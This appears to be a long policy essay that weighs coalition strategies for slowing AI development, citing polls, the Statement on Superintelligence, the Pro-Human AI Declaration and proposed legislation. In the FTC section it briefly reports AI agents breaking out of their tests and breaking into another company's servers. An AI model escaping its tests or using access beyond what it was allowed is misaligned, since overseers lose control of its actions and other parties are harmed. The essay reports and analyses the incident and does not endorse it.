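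Advocates can seek both slower AI development and less concentrated power. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan includes both slower research and spreading power across more companies and countries. But the delay comes from the limits on the pace of research. Spreading power to more developers without those limits could just as easily speed up AI development.

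The AI Now Institute's argument is a better reply. If the companies' political influence is what stops legislators from passing a pause, an audit law or anything else, reducing that influence will help slow AI, even though that alone won't slow it. Transformer adds that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over businesses than researchers do. But campaigners would still have to ask for the slowdown separately, and their allies against the companies might not want one.

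### Supporters the frame could lose

Some people who want AI regulated don't want to attack the companies. Diffusion sorted its respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI, and one of these, the Hopeful Regulators, makes up about 13% of adults. They use AI a lot, trust the government more than most people do and favour strong regulation. But when they had to choose, they preferred supporting business to the wealth version by 52% to 44%, and to the takeover version by 48% to 41%. Gaps this small could be due to chance in a group of this size. Even so, the frame does not excite these people, and Diffusion says a campaign for regulation needs them.

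The even split among Conservatives causes a similar problem. A campaign can win a majority of the public without them, but it will probably want Conservative legislators too, since the next government may otherwise repeal any laws it wins. Campaigners could talk to those legislators about security and to other audiences about billionaires, though García Martínez's experience in Westminster suggests that politicians would notice the argument changing.

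A campaign that treats AI companies as villains might also put off their safety-minded staff. The July letter from AI companies' employees, which asked for tools that could slow automated AI development, had 1,134 signatories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They are useful allies because they know what the companies are building. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" in the first place.

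McCoy could reply that he blames investors and executives, and that most engineers have as little say over a release as anyone else. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed the letter. If even he needs outside help to slow down, that supports the claim that nobody is in charge of the race. It also makes greedy billionaires, the subject of the statement British voters preferred, a less convincing explanation.

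## The case for arguing each harm separately

Advocates of arguing each harm separately think their supporters don't need to agree about who is to blame, as they would in a campaign against tech billionaires, or about what AI might become, as they would in a campaign against superintelligence. A rejected job applicant, a bereaved parent and an expert on biological weapons can each take their own evidence to officials who can act on it.

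### Evidence that stands or falls alone

A legislator who receives a list of ten dangers can't check them all. She will probably check the one or two she knows something about. If one of those is wrong, she has reason to trust the rest less, even if they are unrelated, because she is judging the people who compiled the list.

Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* shows how easily this can happen. The article covers topics from power stations to wartime targeting. Its passage on racism says a study in *Science* looked inside generative AI systems and found that they link the word "pleasant" with white people's names. The study appears to be one from 2017 on word embeddings, an older technique that represents words as lists of numbers. The finding was sound, but a critic could use this mistake to cast doubt on the article's account of an insurer whose algorithm wrongly denies claims,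 even though that account depends on different evidence.

Another article from the same outlet, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, discusses Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. It credits activists who rallied around his case with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before Williams was arrested. A group that worked only on facial recognition would probably have caught the error.

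This protection works only if people see the campaigners as separate, and an organisation that sends ten letters about ten harms still has one reputation. Arguing each harm separately can also make it harder to slow AI. Suppose a legislator hears five independent arguments for a pause and gives each a 30% chance of being good enough to justify one. She should then think it about 83% likely that at least one is good enough (1 − 0.7⁵). But if she hears the arguments years apart, in five different committees, she may reject each in turn without combining the probabilities.

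### People who were hurt, and who should answer for it

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says he was rejected every time. He is suing the company in federal court in San Francisco, claiming that the software disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher*. His lawyers need statisticians and hiring experts, and their opponent is a company that sells office software. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI scripts, their opponents were the film studios. Residents who object to licence-plate cameras mostly have to persuade their city council, and by Waging Nonviolence's count, 68 American cities have rejected or cancelled contracts with one maker of such cameras.

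Almost none of these opponents could build a superintelligence, so the campaigns can win without defeating the largest AI companies. They can also recruit people whom a wider campaign would put off. For example, an electrician who makes her living from data centres might support Mobley.

Many AI ethics researchers would start from documented harm on principle. When a system has hurt someone and there is a record of what went wrong, people can demand that the company that made or used it answer for the harm. The DAIR Institute called for this kind of responsibility in its reply to the 2023 pause letter. With a prediction about future AI, there is no injured person and no record. Arnold and Toner report that some ethics advocates dismiss such predictions as "end-of-days hype". Another worry is that the more people talk about AI as an agent with its own plans, the more easily a company can blame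 the AI for harm.

Few people in this tradition would separate the harms completely, though. *10 reasons to resist AI* lists separate campaign groups and victories for most of the harms, but calls work against racist algorithms "insufficient in isolation", because a fairer algorithm in a courtroom would still help to put people in prison. Many ethics researchers document each harm to establish who is responsible, and they often find that the same few companies are. Their view then comes close to the argument about corporate power.

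### What the law lets each agency do

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gave it. When it makes a rule, it has to name the statute that authorises the rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it exceeds what the statute allows. The Supreme Court has made agency rules harder to defend. In 2022 it required especially clear permission from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

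The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, is a good example. It has traditionally brought cases about "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking rule shuts out one group more than others, whether or not anybody meant it to. Such a case begins with evidence that, say, an employer's screening software disproportionately rejects older applicants or women. The employer can then defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires. Under the main civil rights statute, the employer can still lose if it refused to use a less discriminatory method that would have worked as well. Whether AI is moving too fast has no bearing on such a case, and the EEOC couldn't use that as a reason to act even if every commissioner believed it.

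In April 2023 the heads of four agencies promised to use their existing powers whether a company broke the law by traditional means or with new technology such as AI (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*).

| Agency | What it can act on | Example in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Unfair, deceptive, abusive or discriminatory practices in consumer finance | A lender can't excuse a violation by saying that its algorithm is too complex or too new. |
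| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | Discrimination in housing, education, voting and other areas | It told a court that the Fair Housing Act covers software that screens tenants. |
| EEOC | Discrimination by employers, unions and employment agencies | It explained how disability law applies to hiring software. |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair competition | It made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. |

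The FTC example is the most interesting for people who want to slow AI, because destroying an algorithm is harsher than pausing one. The agency only had to show that the firms had obtained their data improperly, and it needed no theory about where AI was heading.

The statement created no new rights or duties, and it ends with a note to that effect. VentureBeat's *US federal agencies pledge to uphold fairness and equality in AI systems* quotes one critic who found "nothing actionable" in it. Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, praised it for making clear that AI is not exempt from discrimination law. Both had a point, since the agencies were announcing how they meant to use powers they already had.

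#### What became of the joint statement

The Trump administration has since withdrawn much of the guidance behind the statement. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its AI documents, including the one on disability that the joint statement cites (Cullen, 2025, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*). In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents while it reviewed them, including a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms that the statement also relied on (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The CFPB's withdrawals are "not necessarily final" (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*).

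The statutes themselves didn't change. Lawyers who advise employers told Cullen that companies should keep checking their software because the Civil Rights Act still forbids biased tools. Pauline Kim, a law professor, similarly told TechTarget that the EEOC's guidance had only explained how existing law applied.

A change in enforcement did more damage. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move away from disparate-impact cases. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, concludes that the EEOC cannot obey this order and also pursue such claims over hiring software. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* describes an internal memo under which the agency would close all its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025 and leave the workers to sue for themselves. Bias in software is often unintentional,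 so the EEOC was giving up the kind of case that matters most for AI. In April 2024 the EEOC supported Mobley in his lawsuit, and that July the judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let only the disparate-impact claims go ahead. Someone in his position today would have to sue without the EEOC's help.

When a harm is policed by its own agency, enforcement therefore depends on who runs that agency. But the EEOC's retreat didn't oblige the FTC to follow, and the FTC has become more active on AI under the same president.

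#### Rogue agents as a consumer problem

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests in 2026, the FTC began investigating the whole industry. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Under the FTC's statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company deceives its customers if it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choices.

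The FTC has to work with consumer protection law, even though an agent that breaks into another company's servers is frightening for reasons that have little to do with consumer purchases. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas, sent in October, request records of the incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and information about privacy policies. The marketing would matter if, for example, a company had advertised its models as safer than it knew them to be.

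The officials in charge don't seem to share the fear of losing control of AI. Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" in September. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said reviews of the logs showed that the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). He also said companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, which is close to what the ethics researchers say. I doubt he would have investigated anyone if the law had required him to believe in superintelligence before he could act.

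The investigation may still produce no result. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company, though Anthropic had warned potential investors that the inquiry could be very costly and force it to change its models.

Separate harms don't always fall under separate laws, either. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children, and they too relied on consumer protection law. Later that month the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and gig workers' pay (National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026)). That problem rarely appears in open letters about AI, and the FTC could pursue it without anyone first deciding how it compares in importance with extinction.

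### Something nearby to fight

A mother who objects to a chatbot in her son's classroom can raise it at the next meeting of the school board, which can cancel the contract, but someone who objects to superintelligence may have to wait for an international treaty. This may help explain why extinction came last when Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, tested how well different harms motivated British adults to act.

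Some people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe still think campaigners should open with other harms when they talk to the public. They argue that companies lobby most successfully on technical questions that few voters follow, because politicians lose no votes by giving in. Once voters ask candidates about an issue, quietly weakening a safeguard becomes risky. Regulation therefore needs a public that stays organised after the law has passed, and people organise around things they have seen happen to someone they care about. They still consider the extinction argument useful, especially with legislators who have time for a briefing, as ControlAI found.

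The strategy depends on work against nearby harms leading to action on distant ones. A father who asks why nobody can make a companion chatbot reliably safe for his daughter may learn how little control developers have over any of their models. Once a regulator exists for one harm, politicians can give it more to do, as British ministers have done with the Online Safety Act. Incident reports, independent tests and outside oversight would help with both kinds of harm.

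I find the step from a parent's concern to the wider problem more convincing than the step from one law to a broader one. California's law on companion chatbots requires age verification and published procedures for users who talk about self-harm. An office that enforces those rules would need different staff and tests before it could judge whether a model might escape human control. Someone would have to campaign for that extension, and the parents who won the original law might have stopped campaigning by then. People who favor arguing each harm separately generally admit that this widening is unproven.

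The evidence about turnout is also weaker than it looks, because it compares marching through London, which takes most of a day, with signing a petition, which takes a minute. About 300 people came to PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, its largest so far, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures.

### Scattered rules and a danger without victims

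Separate campaigns tend to produce separate rules. When Cullen surveyed American laws on AI in hiring in January 2025, Colorado had passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable measures against algorithmic discrimination, Illinois had barred employers from using ZIP codes in their calculations, and Maryland and New York City required notices to applicants. An employer who hires in all four places has to learn four sets of duties, and none of them addresses biological weapons. Companies cite this variety when they ask for pre-emption, a federal law or order that would stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, whose author works at Social Change Lab, makes a related complaint about protests. It says that victories such as the writers' strike were real but remain "disparate and localized" and do not address the larger risks.

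The campaigns also compete for the same money and the same few hours of committee time. A campaign that can bring a grieving family to testify will usually get more of both than one that presents a graph.

This matters most for dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. The advocacy groups that sued the AI companies in November went to a state court, but private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. A person who fears that a future model will kill her can't easily show an imminent injury or a financial loss. Making companies pay for damage afterwards doesn't help much either. A company that has harmed a child can compensate the family and change its product, but after an extinction there would be no court to order compensation. This gap should worry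 anyone who doesn't put the chance of extinction close to zero.

Advocates who argue each harm separately can still campaign about extinction. ControlAI already runs a specialised campaign on it, with its own evidence, experts and bill. Separate campaigns can also help each other without merging. Arnold and Toner point out that every kind of AI regulation needs officials who understand the technology and better ways to measure what AI systems can do. Companies' marketing teams can currently pick whichever results make them look good. A group that works on bias and a group that works on extinction could both lobby for money to meet these needs and otherwise campaign separately.

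Regulators in Britain work together in a similar way. The authorities for competition, data protection and communications set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined a year later. In 2024 they began a trial service for companies whose new products raised questions for more than one of them. A firm planning to offer financial advice through a chatbot, for instance, could ask about financial and data protection rules together and get a single informal answer, though each regulator still enforced only its own laws.

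None of the four members can stop a company from training a model on the grounds that people might lose control of it, and cooperating doesn't give them that power. The regulator that the Commons committee proposed in November would have it, but only if Parliament passes a new law. Campaigners who fear extinction will need votes for that law from politicians who are more worried about something else.

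## The case for one demand supported for different reasons

A politician worried about children and a colleague worried about extinction can both vote for a regulator with the power to pause AI training, without either having to persuade the other first. Some advocates therefore think campaigners should settle on one demand and let supporters keep their own reasons for it.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

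People can support the same law to protect endangered species for different reasons. Some believe humans have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without settling the deeper principles.

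One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the evidence to calculate them. The commissioners gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had given in the past.

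Sunstein thinks such agreements suit people who have little time and many decisions to make. They are also easier on the losing side, because nobody has rejected its whole outlook and it may win next time. But he warns that people can agree on something bad. If the judges' past sentences were prejudiced, the commissioners copied that prejudice into their guidelines.

He also describes a looser kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators often create agencies this way, agreeing that rules must be "reasonable" or "feasible" and leaving officials who took no part in the agreement to decide what that means. Advocates of AI regulation who all want "responsible AI" may likewise agree only on the phrase. They have agreed on a result if they all want OpenAI to stop training a particular model until an inspector approves it.

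Sunstein was mainly advising judges, who are unelected and have good reason to avoid grand theories. He does not object to such theories in politics, and he credits them with a role in the New Deal and in the women's and environmental movements. His argument therefore shows that a coalition can work without a shared theory, but it gives campaigners no reason to keep quiet about their own.

### How Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI

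In 2018 Seth Baum proposed a way to reconcile people who study AI's current harms with people who study its future ones. He has also argued that policies against long-term catastrophes often bring benefits soon, so their supporters needn't agree on the underlying reasons. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for researchers to bridge near-term and long-term concerns. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that these two labels combine several separate questions, such as how capable the AI is, how certain the harm is and how extreme it is. For example, a researcher who is quite sure that today's systems will cause an extreme harm fits neither label.

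In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) add Sunstein's idea. They propose that both groups set aside their theoretical disagreement when it is unlikely to end soon and the groups share an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas admit that calling AI urgent already takes a side, since some people think the problems can wait.

They suggest four areas where this could work: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules for military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities manipulate citizens. One person may support those limits because they object to surveillance today, and another because they fear that a future government could use such tools to fix its values in place forever.

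None of these policies would slow AI much, though stricter publishing norms might slow it a little. A company can obey a law on disinformation and still build larger models. A pause would cost companies and their customers far more, so its supporters would face more pressure to drop it. Stix and Maas's examples don't show whether an agreement without a shared reason would hold under that pressure.

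Stix and Maas also give thin evidence that unity helps. They mention scientists who agreed on concrete goals in opposing anti-ballistic missile systems and helped prepare the 1972 treaty, and nanotechnology researchers whose public feud in 2003 may have reduced their influence. These cases make the proposal plausible, but Stix and Maas describe each in a single paragraph and don't rule out other explanations.

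They cover in more detail how such an agreement can fail. It can break down when the technology changes, because its members never worked out how far they agreed. Suppose a union and a safety group both support a pause, and researchers then find a reliable way to control very capable AI. The safety group might want to end the pause, while the union would have more reason to keep it, because employers would now trust the AI with more of its members' jobs. An early agreement can also cut off a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy.

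Finally, Stix and Maas worry about vague wording. They contrast a certification scheme that names specific safety tests with the principle that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". People who settle for such a principle stop arguing about their differences and get no policy in return, which Stix and Maas call the worst of both worlds.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in training the most advanced models, has built its membership on that shared demand and describes itself as a coalition of people who want a pause "for whatever reason they may have". It was replying to someone who was highly sceptical about extinction but worried about misinformation, plagiarism and lost jobs, and who asked what the group could offer people like him. It said its community includes artists angry about copyright, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, climate activists,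 and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries, but it didn't say how many of each. Most of its leaders fear extinction above all.

### Why optional reasons add supporters and packages lose them

A hypothetical example shows why a coalition might want to support one demand for different reasons. Suppose a campaign has three reasons for slowing AI (jobs, children and extinction), each reason convinces 40% of the public, and anyone who accepts at least one of them supports slowing AI.

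If each of the three reasons convinces 40% of the public, independently of the others, 78.4% of people would accept at least one (1 − 0.6³) and could support a campaign that lets its members choose their reasons. Only 6.4% would accept all three (0.4³), as they would have to if the campaign required its members to agree with every reason.

But the same people may accept all three reasons, perhaps because they distrust technology generally. Then both figures are 40%, and giving more reasons adds no supporters. The truth probably lies between these cases. For example, half the public might be worriers, who have a 70% chance of accepting any given reason, and the other half sceptics, who have a 10% chance.

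| How the reasons overlap | Accept at least one | Accept all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each reason convinces people independently | 78.4% | 6.4% |
| The same people accept all three | 40% | 40% |
| Half are worriers and half are sceptics | 62.2% | 17.2% |

In this calculation, however much the reasons overlap, a demand attracts at least as many people as its most popular reason if they can accept any one of the reasons, and no more than its least popular reason if they must accept all of them as a package. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning against packages in *Keep the Coalition Large* relies on this upper limit.

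The sum leaves out how much people care. A father who would testify to Congress and a man who mildly agrees with a pollster each count as one supporter. A campaign with 40% of the public, many of them ready to change their vote, might achieve more than one with 78% who will forget it by the next day.

This reasoning also assumes that nobody is put off by hearing a reason they reject. With two independent reasons, the campaign has the support of 64% of the public, and a third adds 14.4 percentage points. If the third reason drives away more than 22.5% of the existing supporters, the campaign ends up smaller than before. An argument about greedy billionaires or human extinction could plausibly alienate some audiences that much.

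How much the extra reasons add also depends on how strong the demand is. Someone who worries about her job might support a six-month pause but see no point in a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Suppose the arguments about jobs and children each persuade only 10% of people to support a ban, while the argument about extinction still persuades 40%. Then 51.4% have at least one sufficient reason, so the two extra reasons add about 11 points, compared with 38 for the milder demand. Optional reasons are therefore most useful when several of them support the policy about equally well.

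### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, comes close to a single demand with optional reasons. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. The reasons appear in a separate introduction and range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and extinction. Someone can sign because of one of these and ignore the rest.

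The Statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, several evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 pause letter. About 5,000 of those came through a petition by Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate power.

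Their reasons differ about as much as their politics. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, talks about human rights and inequality. The actor Stephen Fry fears a power that people could neither understand nor control. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, objects to AI that grooms children and feeds people "slop" to sell advertising, and he claims this is what the big companies mean by "superintelligence", though the Statement uses the word differently. Andrew Critch uses the term "conflationary alliance" for a coalition that needs this kind of misunderstanding to stay together.

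People who want to slow AI in general can't count all these signatories as allies. The institute presented them as wanting controllable AI tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi also reads the statement narrowly, as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

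The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that number by subtracting the 5% who supported the current unregulated development from 100%. The 64% is the better figure because it comes from a question about superintelligence.

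The Statement's clearest effect so far is that politicians quote it. Lord Hunt cited it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, when he asked the British government to lead the way to an international pause. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate, which would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. He quoted both the Statement and the 2023 letter in support in his draft, *AI Data Center Moratorium*. The moratorium is a much broader demand than the one people had signed, and a signatory who wants AI to help cure diseases might well want more data centres.

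### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried a much longer text in March 2026, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It has 33 principles in five groups: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34.) The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, tests of how chatbots affect suicidal users, and criminal penalties for some executives. Another repeats the Statement's call to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions.

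The institute had excluded the AI industry from the New Orleans meeting where participants agreed on the text. About 90 people came without knowing who else would be there, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report by The Verge. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories. Bannon, Rice and Bengio signed again, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed despite the industry's exclusion.

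Few people would sign a text with 33 principles if they had to accept every one. Even if each principle independently convinced 95% of people, only 18% would accept all 33 (0.95³³). The organisers avoided this problem in the version they issued as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles. A conservative who dislikes one rule on liability can therefore sign without lying, and the principles work more like optional reasons.

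The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union research body, supported the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement, in which it put work at the centre of AI policy and called for stronger bargaining rights. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

Because the wording is so loose, a legislator who sees 313 organisations on the list can't tell how many of them would lobby for a ban on superintelligence and how many signed because of the sections on children.

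The organisers' own survey has a similar limitation. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. Each figure measures support for a separate principle. The share who want all three could be anywhere from 14% to 69%, depending on how the answers overlap.

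The Declaration has made it easier for groups to campaign together with different messages. Ekō wants a million people to sign it, and its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, opens by accusing billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman of infiltrating government to keep AI unregulated. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted in Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of trying to supplant the human person and the family. Many readers of each message might not sign a version based on the other, but the principles behind both are the same.

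The Declaration's other results are mostly further meetings and organisations. In September Sanders spoke about AI legislation at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, and one of the institute's founders co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which aims to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy. The Declaration may have helped bring these about, though the people involved already knew each other.

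### When the demand has to become a law

The main objection to this approach is that people who agree on a demand may stop agreeing once it has to be written into law. The Statement's signatories didn't have to decide which systems count as superintelligence, who measures scientific consensus, or how much public support is enough. Its supporters also describe the demand differently. Hunt treats it as a call for a pause, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

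Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar had to be more precise when they wrote their bill. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Opponents could argue that some systems already on sale meet that definition. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release referred instead to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A company could have to destroy a model under the first definition but be free to sell it under the second.

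The bill also includes provisions that the Statement's signatories had never discussed. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the ban would be permanent, which removes the Statement's two conditions for lifting it. Advanced AI development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design weapons.

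Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously while calling for "a more measured approach". He is also concerned about the danger, since he wants the United States and China to make an enforceable deal on AI. Casar said others had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. And although Bannon and Glenn Beck had signed the Statement, both sponsors of the bill were progressives.

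But people who share a reason also disagree about what the law should say. Sanders and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI both fear that superintelligence could destroy humanity, but Miotti has shown congressional offices a different draft, which would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. ControlAI's British bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security, while the American one defines it partly by how well it thinks. An AI that could paralyse a government's computers but did badly at most other tasks might meet the British definition but not that part of the American one. A campaign built on a single reason would also have to settle what to ban and how to define it.

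Zvi answers the objection by saying that a public statement doesn't need to ask for a particular policy. Its purpose is to show people how many others oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, and the details can come later. This is a fair defence of the Statement, and ControlAI's experience in Westminster suggests that politicians find it easier to speak once they know that colleagues agree. But this defence doesn't help the signatories choose between two bills.

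Legislators could leave the details to an agency, as they have when requiring rules to be "reasonable". The US Supreme Court's recent limits on agency rules have made this riskier. A new AI department that tried to halt a company's largest training run under a vague law would probably lose in court.

A coalition would do better to make its demand specific before collecting signatures, as Stix and Maas also advise. It could ask, for instance, that no company start a training run above a stated size until an inspector has approved its safety tests. This demand would probably attract fewer signatories than the Statement did, but they would know what they had promised to support.

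Coalition members' different reasons would still matter when opponents offered amendments. If Congress proposed to exempt military systems, a group worried about children using chatbots might accept, since it would still get everything it wanted, but a group worried about people losing control of AI would have to refuse. Members therefore need to tell each other early which exemptions would make them leave.

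## Which harms slowing AI would reduce

Coalition members can bargain sensibly over exemptions only if they know what slower AI development would do for each of them. Delaying more capable models would also delay the harms that grow with capability. But harm from software already in use would continue during a pause until somebody changed the software or switched it off.

### Bias and other harms from systems already in use

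If every AI company stopped training new models tomorrow, an employer that bought software in 2024 to rank job applicants could keep using it. Software that ranked women too low before the pause would still do so. The pause might delay a fairer replacement, though a newer model could just as easily be worse. Slower deployment would help more, because fewer employers would adopt such software, but it wouldn't help people who apply to employers that already have it.

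Similarly, a pause would protect children only from later and perhaps more persuasive chatbots, not from the ones they use now. A company can add age checks to its current chatbot, or change how it responds to a child who talks about suicide, whether or not anyone is training a larger model.

A more direct remedy for bias is to test whether software rejects one group more often than another, and to hold companies liable when the disparity is unlawful. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination would have made companies assess their systems every year and report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Legislators repealed it in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026).

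Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the replacement, which applies from January 2027. An employer that lets software materially influence its hiring will have to tell applicants so. If it rejects an applicant, it will have 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct any incorrect personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. Under detailed rules the state adopted on 19 November, a company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

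These rights would help an applicant whose employment history contained a mistake. They are less useful against bias, which can usually be detected only by comparing many applicants. A woman whose data is accurate can't demand that her low score be corrected, because the act exempts scores and predictions, and she can't learn from her own rejection how the software treats other women. The yearly assessment that might have revealed a pattern is no longer required. She can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the new act confirms that the developer and the employer can both be liable, each for its share of the fault.

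Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and a court order currently prevents him from doing so. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case on its side. Under the order, which both parties requested, the attorney general may not pursue violations that occur before the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI still had time in late November to make that request. Coloradans may therefore gain rights on 1 January that nobody can enforce for months. That is a poor result for people who campaign against bias, but a pause in training wouldn't improve it.

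### Biological weapons

AI could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining work that used to require years of training. This danger grows as models improve, so slower development would postpone it. The danger's current size is harder to judge. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. But someone who gets excellent answers from a chatbot may still lack the laboratory skills to use them.

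*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on separate tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

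Four people in the AI group completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the other group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

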